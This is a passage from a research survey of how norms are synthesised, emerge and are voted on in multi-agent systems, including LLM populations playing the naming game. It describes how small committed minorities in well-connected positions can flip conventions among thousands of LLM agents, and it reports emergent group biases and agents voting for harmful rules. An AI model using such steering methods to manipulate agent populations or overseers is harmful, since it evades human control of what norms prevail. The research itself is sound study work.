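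*Silk* (2016), by Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues, lets each agent learn whether following a norm benefits it, whereas IRON's cars ignored norms at random. A central "generator" monitors a junction and predicts what will happen in the next time step. If it predicts a collision, it issues a law that cars cannot break. If it predicts only an unsafe situation, such as cars from crossing directions entering the junction together, it recommends a norm under which a car should stop.

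Each car then tries stopping and going, and learns from the rewards. When it leaves, it passes its experience to new cars travelling in the same direction. Mashayekhi's thesis, *Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), reports that east–west cars learned to accept the recommendation and north–south cars learned to reject it. The result was a workable rule giving north–south traffic priority.

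The cars were free to choose, but the rewards made this outcome likely. An east–west car earned 4 points for stopping while the cars on both sides of it drove on, and a north–south car earned only 0.5 for doing the same. When all cars had the same rewards, north–south traffic gained priority in 502 of 1,000 runs, about what chance would produce.

The rule was also unfair to east–west drivers, who could wait a long time in heavy traffic. To fix this, Mashayekhi had the generator step in when cars had waited five ticks, using its lawmaking power to hold back the crossing traffic for one tick. With this correction, trips took 24.7 ticks on average, against 29.4 with traffic lights that respond to waiting cars. Without it, the figures were 25.7 and 27.8. These lights were a tougher comparison than the ones used to test IRON, and the advantage over them was smaller. The correction also limits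 the cars' freedom, because the generator can overrule what they have learned.

### What people still decide

The methods need different kinds of information, and somebody has to supply it.

| Method | What it observes | What counts as trouble | What the norms are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer reading logs | Whatever the system records | Anything the engineer notices | Can remain unstated |
| IRON and SIMON | What agents see and do, in partial views of the system | A collision, or another conflict that a program can detect | Avoiding conflicts with few norms |
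| Revision from labelled records | Whole histories of behaviour | A history labelled bad | Any objective that can sort good histories from bad |
| Silk | The entire junction | A predicted collision or unsafe situation | Avoiding both, without very long waits |

None of these methods lets agents propose a norm, object to one or vote on it, but agents do have some influence through their behaviour. If cars keep breaking one of IRON's norms without crashing, the norm's necessity score falls and IRON drops it. A Silk recommendation has no effect if every car rejects it. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) uses a formula that includes both the agents' objectives and the system's to help decide whether to adopt a norm. An application of IRON to online communities gives users more influence by treating a post as a conflict when enough of them complain about it,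 though a program still writes the rules.

People also lose much of their role, since nobody has to approve a norm before IRON sends it to the cars. They mostly choose the objective and set up the monitor, but these choices can matter a great deal. IRON's junction norms are meant only to prevent collisions. Morales and colleagues note that keeping traffic moving would conflict with this goal, because preventing collisions means making cars stop. Even a setting that looks purely technical can determine which accidents the system allows. IRON retained the norm about keeping a distance because its necessity of 0.33 was above the 0.2 threshold for dropping norms. If an engineer raised the threshold to 0.5 to get a shorter list, IRON would probably drop that norm, and cars would occasionally run into the one in front.

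## How do norms form among agents without anyone writing them?

IRON's norms come from a central program, but no one writes a convention, such as unloaded robots backing out for loaded ones. The fleet ends up with this rule as a by-product of each robot trying only to save time. Researchers study how conventions form using a much simpler problem, in which agents have to agree on a name.

### The naming game

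In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings. No name is better than any other, and no agent earns anything for what the group as a whole does.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each agent earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt explained this scoring and listed its last five meetings, but did not mention that there was a group. In one version the only names were Q and M, and the researchers measured how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose between them after different histories. Their measurements make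 it possible to follow a few meetings among four agents, A, B, C and D.

With no history, the model picks M 50.8 per cent of the time. Suppose A picks Q and B picks M, so both lose 50 points, while C and D both pick M and gain 100. A has seen its partner use M and has a 95.1 per cent chance of switching to it. C has a 99 per cent chance of repeating its winning choice, so if A and C meet next, they will probably match on M. B has seen its partner use Q and almost certainly switches to it, so if B meets D, which still uses M, both lose. After these meetings, A and C are nearly certain to choose M again, and B has an 84.8 per cent chance of returning to it. A single lucky match has left three of the four agents favouring M, although D, which was part of that match, now leans towards Q.

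Longer memories can turn a small lead into a convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that a simple rule describes agents' choices well: pick the name that recent partners have used most. Suppose agents follow this rule exactly, remember five partners each, and 60 per cent of choices happen to be M. The probability that an agent has seen M at least three times in five is

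10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

After every agent has had five more meetings, about 68 per cent of choices are M. The share rises to 81, 95 and then 99.9 per cent after each further five meetings. If Q had been ahead by chance, Q would have taken over in the same way.

### Preferences that no single agent has

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three generations of Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose among ten letters, and every group settled on one. This took no more than about 30 meetings per agent, except with Llama 2, the oldest model. Groups of 200 needed about as many meetings per agent as small groups.

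Chance alone did not decide which letter won. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly preferred A from the start. When the choice was between Q and M, single agents of all four models showed no measurable preference, yet groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups did so in 36. Claude groups settled on M in 26 runs, which is much weaker evidence of a group bias, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

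The preference comes from how the model responds to its history, so asking the model once to pick a letter would not reveal it. If a Llama 3.1 agent tries M and then Q, and fails both times, it picks M next with a probability of 84.8 per cent. If it tries Q and then M, and fails both times, it picks Q next with a probability of 45.1 per cent. A model that treated the letters alike would be equally likely to return to its first choice in both cases. This difference raises the overall chance of choosing M to 56 per cent by an agent's third meeting, and the lead then grows.

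Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with eleven pairs of more sensitive words. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 possible histories, so they recorded how four models responded to each one and used the results to simulate groups too large to run directly. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create a new one. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 started out with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of GPT-4o chose "his" and groups of Phi-4 chose "her".

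Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Among agents that held opinions instead of choosing names, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups went from 20 to 500 agents. Testing one agent, or a handful, may therefore reveal little about what thousands will do. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that the terms that prevail among many agents may have no author to hold responsible.

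### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with a group in which every agent remembered the same single name, then added a "committed minority" of agents that always chose the other name. The two names coexisted when this minority was too small, but the whole group switched when it was large enough.

| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
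|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own. In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough. The comparison between models is rough, because each figure comes from ten runs at most and the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five. But in three of the four models, the groups' favoured name was clearly harder to replace.

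In these games any agent could meet any other, which is rare in practice. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the recorded responses of the same four models to simulate up to 100,000 agents, each of which could meet only its neighbours in a network. In the most uneven network, about half of the agents had four or five neighbours and a few had close to 100. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest neighbours.

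In a network of 10,000 agents, someone who wanted to change a convention might need around 300 committed agents if they were well placed, or around 3,500 if they were badly placed. These agents would only have to keep using the alternative, without hacking or deceiving anyone. These figures are medians, and the number needed varied a good deal. For some pairs of words, between 1 and 32 agents out of 10,000 could overturn the less favored convention in Llama groups, while a few conventions gave way only when every agent was committed to the alternative.

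### Did the agents only repeat what they had read?

Language models learn from text that includes a good deal of game theory. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the agents may have been reproducing what they had learned about similar games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same name. Fewer could predict how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's list of names after a match, which makes it trivial that the agent uses the name again.

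Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that repeating a winning name explains how two agents agree, but not how a whole group does. If every pair kept to its first successful name, different pairs would be stuck with different names. When questioned, the models also all assumed they were playing against one opponent, so they could hardly have been following a script about groups. And a script that ends in agreement would not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an agreement they have already reached.

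These replies make a memorised outcome unlikely, and the preference for M is especially hard to trace to a textbook. They do not show that the agents would coordinate equally well in a situation unlike anything in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing that with a newly invented game, but it is hard to invent one that is both unfamiliar and worth studying. The objection matters less for the question of who makes the norms, since agents that coordinate because of their training data still produce a rule that no designer or overseer chose.

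More recent work supports part of the original result. The studies by Flint and by Passaro share authors with the original study and reuse one set of recorded responses, so they extend it rather than check it independently. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, a separate team, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a different model, in 432 runs with 16 agents and ten letters. Their agents quickly reduced the ten letters to two or three, but only a minority of runs reached a single letter within the first 400 meetings. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes simulations with language models as "emerging but still unreliable" and uses simple agents instead, because each of their rules can be inspected and switched off.

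### Community norms on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, offers them no set reward for behaving alike. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of 148,000 of these agents from 27 January to 28 February 2026, including about a million posts and three million comments.

Researchers looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, using software to cluster each community's posts by meaning. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each cluster and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It found one in 406 of the 861 clusters, spread across 130 communities.

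Feng and colleagues checked these judgements against posts about mbc-20, a token-trading scheme whose posts all contain the same snippet of code. The language model's descriptions almost perfectly matched the presence of the code. This is good evidence that the model could identify what a cluster was about, but not that the cluster was a norm. On 9 February, for example, agents published 356,389 mbc-20 posts, 96 per cent of all posts that day, but agents running the same script would produce such a cluster without having learned anything from one another.

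The flood of token posts also reached 47 of 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, which let Feng and colleagues test whether agents enforced norms there. Across the 160, they found 886 posts that discussed the scheme and classed 305 as complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also appeared in 30 communities that had received no token posts, which the researchers interpret as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries. The agents may equally have been complaining about the site as a whole. The analysis counts objections but does not measure whether they made any agent stop posting.

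Feng and colleagues came closest to testing the human owners' influence by comparing what an agent wrote with its public persona, a short description of its interests. They counted a match when the two were more alike than 95 per cent of random pairings. Matches made up 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments. Chance alone would produce 5 per cent, so personas explain almost nothing about what agents posted.

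But an agent's persona would not show whether its owner had told it to post about tokens every hour, and only about a fifth of the agents had a persona long enough to analyse. Feng and colleagues also cite research by Ning Li, who used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. MoltNet therefore shows that communities had recognisable styles and that some agents objected to intrusions, but not that the agents would have developed those styles or objections without human influence.

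### Norm or shared habit?

Agents built on the same model may behave alike without following a norm, much as two copies of the same calculator give the same answer. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that would distinguish a norm from a shared habit without examining the agents' internals.

Researchers first ask whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group. If it does, they remove whatever allows agents to reward or punish one another and see whether the pattern disappears. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape would keep doing so even if none of them reacted to the others, so drinking there is not a norm. A pattern that persists can still be a norm if the group itself once maintained it, as when people follow a rule that nobody enforces any more.

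Finally, the researcher runs the system many times from similar starting points to see whether it can settle on different outcomes. High-speed trading firms constantly respond to one another, but competition always pushes them towards the highest speed that technology allows. The firms do not choose that outcome, so Anagnou and Salge do not count it as a norm. They contrast the firms with pricing programs that, in a simulated market, punished rivals for undercutting them and settled on different prices in different runs.

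By these tests, small groups playing the naming game do form norms, though they pass the last test only weakly because some names win so often. Very large groups fail because every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word, but that verdict seems too strict. In some of these cases the losing word would also be stable if a group started out using it, and Passaro and colleagues showed that committed minorities can often overturn conventions among 10,000 agents. The agents keep using the word because the others use it, even if the model's biases determine which word they reach first. Such a convention can change when enough of an agent's partners switch, whereas changing a habit that each agent has separately requires changing the agents themselves.

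In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, language models often gave up their own correct answer after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. The models had apparently picked up conformity from human writing. No group was maintaining a norm, because the "participants" were lines in a prompt and could not react to anything. If such models worked together and could reward agreement, the habit might become a real norm.

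Other researchers use stricter definitions, which require an inner motivation to follow and enforce the rule, or intentions that the group shares. By those definitions, it is unclear whether any language-model agents have norms. Experiments can settle the question under Anagnou and Salge's approach, but few researchers have run them. In the naming game, the researchers supplied the points that made matching worthwhile, so the results show that models can sustain a norm when something rewards it, but not which norms they would form without a reward. Nobody supplied such points on Moltbook, but Feng and colleagues pooled a month of posts and did not test whether each community grew more uniform or what happened without votes and replies.

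A platform could gather better evidence by hiding votes and replies from some communities to see whether their styles disappear, and by starting several copies of one community to see whether they diverge. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of working systems with communication between the agents cut off. They also warn that researchers should measure what agents do rather than what they write, because an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

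### Where unwritten norms break down

In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, isolated groups of agents also formed their own habits, or sub-conventions. Every agent had three fixed partners, but some networks consisted of tight clusters with few links between them, and these networks kept more letters in use. Agents within a cluster matched most of the time, while those that linked clusters did worse because their partners expected different things. A long memory made matching harder for the linking agents because it preserved more of the conflicting meetings. Robots that travel between the east wing of a warehouse and the rest of the building would have the same problem.

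More mixing among agents does not reliably help. Passaro and colleagues found that large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each had four fixed partners. The same change to four fixed partners switched the preferred word of GPT-4o groups from "tall" to "short". In all these experiments, every agent in a group used the same model. A group that combined GPT-4o with Phi-4 might be pulled towards "his" and "her" at once.

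Agents can also misread an unwritten rule, and they have no text to check. If all the loaded robots a newcomer meets happen to be large, it could conclude that small robots back out for large ones. Its behaviour would look correct until a large empty robot met a small loaded one. In the naming game a wrong guess immediately loses the agent points, which makes the convention easy to learn, but many real mistakes have delayed consequences or none that the agent notices. The agents in *NormGym*, which learned only from their own violations, would have particular trouble with such mistakes.

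Conflicts that depend on one another are probably the hardest case, and the naming game doesn't include them. When two agents in that game choose different names, only those two are worse off, and both know it at once. But suppose robots that meet in aisle 7 get into the habit of backing out into the main corridor. This suits the two that met, so they repeat it, while half a dozen others wait behind them. The delayed robots never interact with the ones that delayed them in a way that either could learn from.

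Even if every robot bore the full consequences of its behavior, trial and error could leave them stuck with a poor combination of habits. Ten linked situations with two possible habits each give 1,024 combinations. Changing one habit may make things worse even when changing two together would help, as with SENSE's norms about stopping at junctions and keeping a distance. SENSE could compare whole combinations in simulation. Agents that only adjust to their last few partners can't do that, but agents that can talk could describe the problem and propose both changes at once.

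## How can agents propose explicit norms and have them adopted?

Suppose the robots' habit of backing out of aisle 7 into the main corridor has become a written rule. A robot stuck in the corridor may notice the harm long before an engineer finds it in the logs, but it sees only its own part of the warehouse and may not know which change would help. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) therefore splits the work. Ordinary agents report problems, "synthesiser" agents draft and vote on changes, and an approver called the "Oracle" accepts or rejects the result.

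### From complaint to norm

Each robot gets a synthesiser when it joins the system, and each synthesiser looks after a group of robots and sees only what concerns them. A robot can request a change on four grounds:

- Obeying the current norms leads to a conflict, such as a blocked corridor.
- The robot keeps concluding that breaking a norm is the rational choice.
- A new or revised norm could bring a better result for the robot or the whole system.
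- The robot is dissatisfied with the current norms, for example because they forbid a quicker way of reaching its goal.

These grounds overlap, since a robot that loses time to a ban every day will probably also conclude that breaking it pays.

The stuck robot fills in a template with the situation and its reason for complaining, and can propose a norm if it is able to write one. Its synthesiser filters the request and may dismiss it with an automatic reply. Otherwise, the synthesiser drafts a change, such as allowing robots to back into the corridor only when no one is waiting there, and checks that it would prevent the conflict. Synthesisers handle one request at a time and queue the rest, so a busy warehouse could build up a backlog. *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of MAS* (Yan, 2026) suggests relieving such bottlenecks by simplifying the process or handing some of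 the rule management to the working agents.

The synthesiser then posts its draft on a discussion board, where the other synthesisers can object or suggest changes. The synthesisers decide by consensus or by a vote. If they reject the draft, the robot's synthesiser can explain why, so that the robot can submit a better request. The robots cannot read the board. Morris-Martin and colleagues considered letting them, but every robot would then need the ability to follow the discussion, and the researchers wanted simple agents to be able to take part. For the same reason, they do not require ordinary agents to draft norms.

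A draft that passes goes to the final approver, which has access to the whole system's state. It checks that the change fits the system's purpose and any external rules, and that frequent revisions are not making the system unstable. The approver can be a program, or a person where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Once a norm is approved, the synthesisers announce it to their robots, post it where all of them can look, or tell a few robots that pass it on. Some kinds of robot decide once whether to follow the norm, and others reconsider every time it applies. If most robots break it, the society may need to review it and perhaps remove it.

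In *Decentralised Runtime Norm Synthesis*, a summary of her doctoral research, Morris-Martin (2020) argues that the participating agents are the best actors for changing norms, but her framework gives them less power than this suggests. A robot can start the process and ignore the resulting norm, but it cannot vote or watch the debate. Synthesisers, which are also agents, do the voting, but the designer builds them and supplies their knowledge of the system's goals.

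### Turning a complaint into logic

*Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) implements the framework up to the point where a norm is approved. It does not cover how agents learn of a norm and decide whether to adopt it. Its agents try to visit every room in a simulated building, and they always obey the norms.

The rules of the building are in InstAL, a formal language for institutions. Some rules say what an action counts as: if an agent enters a room, it has "arrived". Others say which facts an event starts or ends, so that arriving gives an agent permission to leave. Others define one fact in terms of others. The capacity rule is of this last type:

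capacity exceeded in room L **when** the occupancy of L is X, the maximum for L is Y, and X is greater than Y

When an agent complains, it tells its synthesiser what it did, what happened, what it expected and why. The synthesiser also receives a trace of the system's state when the agent acted, with up to three states before and up to three after. From the trace, software extracts examples of facts that should and should not have held. It passes these and the current rules to XHAIL, a logic-learning program that searches for a revision of the rules consistent with the examples.

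XHAIL can add or delete a rule, and add or remove a condition within one. To allow this, the software rewrites each revisable rule so that XHAIL can switch off any of its conditions or attach an exception. If XHAIL attaches an exception that has no conditions of its own, the exception covers every case and the rule can never apply, so the software deletes the rule (De Vos, 2025, *Evolving Normative Systems*).

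De Vos also traces the capacity rule through a small example. Room R1 is limited to one agent and is empty at time 0. Agent A1 enters, and the occupancy at time 1 is one, within the limit. Agent A2 then enters, raising the occupancy to two at time 2, and the system reports a violation. In the experiment, an agent in A2's position leaves the room and asks its synthesiser for a change.

Now suppose there was a meeting in R1, and that the society wants to let extra agents into meetings. The trace contains the fact that a meeting was taking place, and the key example is that no violation should have held at time 2. XHAIL can satisfy this by adding a condition:

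capacity exceeded in room L **when** the occupancy of L is X, the maximum for L is Y, X is greater than Y, **and there is no meeting in L**

If A1 and A2 repeat the same steps during a meeting, the system no longer reports a violation. The limit still applies to R1 the rest of the time.

Deleting the capacity rule would also have removed the violation at time 2. XHAIL can rule out deletion only if it has an example where a violation should stand, such as an overcrowded room with no meeting. Some traces had too few examples, so XHAIL proposed deleting the whole rule. The final approver rejected these proposals.

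It could do so because it had a record of revisions it would not accept, so somebody had already decided that the capacity rule should survive. The agents' complaints could not have settled this, because the agents were programmed to treat any violation they met as a fault in the rules. An agent that walked into an overcrowded room with no meeting would also have complained.

### Four experiments

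Morris-Martin and colleagues tested each kind of revision in eight runs, with eight ordinary agents and two synthesisers.

| Revision needed | Fault in the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a rule | The first agent to enter a room received a violation for being early | Worked in 6 of 8 runs |
| Add a rule | Nothing recorded that an agent was in a room after it arrived | Worked in 5 of 8 runs |
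| Add an exception | The capacity limit applied even during meetings | Worked in all 8 runs |
| Remove a rule and a condition together | The early-arrival rule was back, and an impossible condition let agents keep permission to enter a room they were already in | Worked in every revision task in all 8 runs |

The differences between the rows mean little, because five successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 91 per cent. The results therefore do not show that adding a rule is harder than removing one. The double revision never failed, although it was apparently the hardest task. The researchers had altered the agents for this experiment so that one agent would notice both faults and report them in a single request, which may have made the task easier.

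The failures came from the synthesisers' partial view. A synthesiser's trace includes only the moments when one of its own agents was acting. To learn what an action led to, it needs the states before and after it. If an agent from the other group acts next, the second state is missing, and XHAIL has no example of the effect it is supposed to correct. In two of the runs that called for removing a rule, XHAIL could not compute a solution. In three of the runs that called for adding one, the researchers had to stop some unfinished searches by hand.

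If the eight agents were split into two equal groups and took turns at random, the second state would be missing about half the time. With ten equal groups, it would be missing nine times in ten. A fault that affects many agents produces many requests, so one of them may still arrive with a complete trace, and Morris-Martin and colleagues expect most revisions in a running system to go ahead for this reason. A rare fault would produce fewer requests, so a complete trace would be less likely.

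The researchers first let synthesisers see the full record, but found that it contained a lot of irrelevant information. Partial traces mostly gave the same results and made the process considerably faster. Speed matters because the search can become unmanageable as the number of possible revisions grows. To keep the search small, the researchers also marked by hand which rules XHAIL could revise, so the agents could complain about anything but could change only the marked rules.

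The experiments provide little evidence about voting. Instead of discussing the new rules, the other synthesiser checked whether its own agents could carry out the disputed action under them, and voted yes if they could. There were only two synthesisers, so the "majority" was that single vote. One question in Morris-Martin's doctoral research was whether a norm made for one agent's needs would suit the whole system. The agents in these experiments all wanted to visit the same rooms, so what suited one nearly always suited the rest. A harder test would include agents that hold meetings and agents that need an uncrowded room to work in.

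### Assistants that vote on limits

The idea of synthesisers came partly from *Robust regulation adaptation in multi-agent systems* (Campos, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2012), which simulated 12 computers sharing a file. Three "assistant" agents each looked after a group of the computers. Two norms limited how much of its bandwidth a computer could use and how many others it could send the file to at once. The wording of these norms never changed, but every 50 time steps the assistants voted on the numbers in them.

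Each assistant looks for similar situations in its memory and averages the limits it used then, giving more weight to those that worked well. It votes for this average, and the value with the most votes wins. An assistant whose computers are not waiting for data can cast a blank vote if other computers still are, which leaves the decision to the groups that need a change. If there is a tie, the limit stays the same. With three assistants, a limit changes only if at least two vote for the same value or only one casts a non-blank vote.

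Sharing the file took 986.2 time steps with a simplified version of BitTorrent, a common file-sharing method. It took 793.1 with assistants and fixed limits, and 732.6 when the assistants could vote to adjust the limits. Voting saved about 8 per cent, but most of the improvement over BitTorrent came from other things the assistants did, such as suggesting which computers should connect. The fastest system also used the network about 69 per cent more heavily than BitTorrent.

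Campos and colleagues then added computers that exceeded the limits. The assistants detected only that sharing had slowed down, and responded by tightening the limits for everyone, without looking for offenders or punishing them. In the worst case, rule-breaking added 16 per cent to the sharing time, compared with 24 per cent under fixed limits.

This keeps the system working, but it can be hard on agents that obey. If a driver always exceeds the speed limit by 20 per cent, the limit has to fall to about 83 kilometres per hour to bring that driver down to 100, and law-abiding drivers then have to travel at 83. An agent might object to this if it could file a complaint, but the computers in this design cannot.

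### Agents that submit and vote on their own norms

Riveret, Artikis and colleagues use no assistants in *Self-governance by Transfiguration*. Fifty agents learn by trial and error whether to act with care or neglect. Neglect usually earns an agent 5 points, but an accident loses it 90. Neglect causes an accident 5 per cent of the time when the world is safe and 10 per cent when it is dangerous.

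An agent with a clear preference turns it into a proposed norm. Suppose an agent, Tom, values care at 4 and neglect at 2 when the world is safe. Neglect is 1 below their average of 3, so Tom supports a ban on it with a strength of 1. Every agent with a proposal submits one, and the most common proposal becomes the motion. If three agents propose the ban with strengths of 2, 3 and 4, their average strength is 3. Multiplying this by a factor the researchers set, here 10, gives a penalty of 30 points.

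All the agents then vote, and a majority puts the norm into force. An agent is more likely to vote yes if the penalty is close to what it thinks the offence deserves:

chance of voting yes = 1 ÷ (1 + gap ÷ (τ × average strength))

The gap is the difference between the agent's own strength and the average, and τ is a leniency setting. An agent that opposes the ban altogether votes no. Tom's gap is 2, so with τ at 0.1 the formula gives him a 13 per cent chance of voting yes, although the paper's worked example gives 1 per cent. With τ at 1, his chance is 60 per cent. Tom's opinion of neglect is the same in both cases, so the researchers' choice of τ can decide whether a motion passes.

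Over 100 runs, agents with this system learned to be careful faster than agents without it, and nearly all the norms they passed favoured care. But in at least one run, they voted at step 41 to make neglect compulsory, after many agents had been careless without having an accident. An agent that is careless 20 times in a safe world has about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding an accident, and could easily conclude that neglect is worthwhile.

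Such a mistake is difficult to undo because this version has no procedure for repealing a norm, and the penalty discourages agents from trying the forbidden action and discovering that it is better. Riveret and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stall learning in this way. Voting early risks entrenching a mistake. If agents vote late, the norm may only record what they already do, though that could still help newcomers.

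### Making the most popular strategy the rule

In *Managing the commons* (Ghorbani and Bravo, 2016), 100 agents live off a shared resource that regrows, like a fishery. Each has a strategy, such as "consume 10 units every 20 time steps". An agent that runs short of energy copies its most successful neighbour's strategy or tries a new one, but no agent drafts a norm.

The agents "meet" at fixed intervals. If enough of them are short of energy, the most common strategy becomes a rule that no agent can break. Their private strategies keep changing while the rule is in force, which amounts to a change of opinion, and a later meeting can replace the rule with the strategy that is most common by then.

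Agents could make rules in half of the 324,000 runs, and on average both the resource and the agents did better in those runs. Agents with this option made a rule about two thirds of the time, but never when a change required every agent to be dissatisfied. Longer gaps between meetings and higher thresholds for change both led to worse results.

A strategy became the rule if it was the most common one, which is a weak requirement. With about 60 possible strategies, one could in principle win with three supporters out of 100. The agents' rule sometimes left them with less energy than they would have had with no rule. The possible actions included losing 5 units of energy, which was meant to represent accidents such as a fisher losing a boat. Yet in one environment with a small, slow-growing resource, the most frequently chosen rule required every agent to lose 5 units every second time step.

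| Design | Who notices a problem | Who drafts | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris-Martin and colleagues | Ordinary agents | Synthesisers | A draft that most other synthesisers and the final approver accept |
| Campos and colleagues | Assistants | Assistants, within a fixed wording | The value with the most assistants' votes |
| Riveret and colleagues | Every agent, through its own rewards | Every agent | The most common proposal, if a majority of agents supports it |
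| Ghorbani and Bravo | Agents short of energy | No one | The most common strategy, if enough agents are dissatisfied |

Only the design with synthesisers includes a final approver that can refuse what the voters want. Such an approver could have stopped both the compulsory neglect and the compulsory loss of energy. But an approver that works from a list of forbidden revisions can stop only those on the list, so the designer would have had to foresee that agents might vote for carelessness.

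### Do Ostrom's principles work for software?

Morris-Martin and colleagues justify involving agents by appealing to Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that share resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. The framework draws on two of the eight principles she identified behind the arrangements that lasted. One is that rules should fit local conditions. The other is that most people affected by the rules "are included in the group who can modify these rules" (*Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*).

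*Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (2013) argues that the principles are general enough to help many kinds of groups work better. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated them into formal logic for software that has to share scarce resources. They argue that in such systems, a lasting method of distribution matters more than an ideal distribution at any moment.

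Whether the principles transfer depends on why they work for people. One reason is local knowledge, since fishers know things about their waters that a distant official does not. This should carry over to any software agent that observes something a central program misses, such as a robot that finds a spill in an aisle without cameras. In Ghorbani and Bravo's model, obstacles to rule change made results worse, which they see as consistent with Ostrom. But they built the model to reproduce patterns from human communities, so it is weak evidence about software in general.

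Another reason is that people may be more willing to keep and defend a rule they helped make. A program has no such tendency unless its design or training produces one, and none of these experiments tested for one. The agents in Morris-Martin's work and in Ghorbani and Bravo's could not disobey. Riveret and colleagues had to program their agents to propose norms and vote, because an individual agent had no clear incentive to do either.

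Ostrom's principle about who should be included raises a further difficulty, because the agents may not be the ones most affected by the rules. If warehouse robots vote to speed up in the corridors, they endanger the people who walk there. *Self-governing systems* (2025), which considers self-governing groups of humans and AI systems, treats an AI system as an agent but not a person, and warns that it may be acting for someone outside the group. On that view, the principle calls for including the warehouse workers, while the robots take part only as a source of information.

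Software agents are also easy to copy. In a system where each agent has one vote, a company with 20 robots among 50 could add 11 more and hold a majority of the 61. Ostrom's first principle, that a community should clearly define who has rights to the resource, could help prevent this, but only if the designer counts owners instead of robots.

Ostrom also describes rules in layers. Everyday rules are the easiest to change, and the higher rules that govern those changes stay fixed in the meantime. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis note that this helps people know what to expect. The synthesiser framework has the same structure, since agents can revise the capacity rule but not the voting procedure or the approver's list. However, members of a human community may also be able to change the higher rules, though this is slower and harder, while agents in the 2023 system have no way to do so.

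A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether agents are more committed to norms they help make. Researchers could let one group of agents propose and vote for a norm, impose the same norm on a second group, leave both groups free to break it, and compare how often each obeys. If there were no difference, the reason to let software agents take part would be their knowledge.

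## Do rules that AI agents write for themselves work?

Language-model agents can write norms in prose or code, so they do not need a synthesiser to turn their complaints into rules. Three early systems each tried part of this rule-making process. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) put ten agents in a simulated town and gave three of them norms to promote, such as not smoking indoors. In all five runs, every agent adopted the smoking norm through conversation and observation, without a vote. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed rules for legal dilemmas, argued for them and voted, with ten points for the winner, but the rules that passed had no effect on anyone. Laws did have effects in *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where a separate language model revised them after lawsuits between a company and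 its three workers. The workers could sue but not vote, and their welfare averaged 67.5, compared with 58.8 when there was no law.

Two experiments from 2026 put the pieces together. Their agents propose rules, vote on them and then have to live with the result.

### Voted rules against evolved rules

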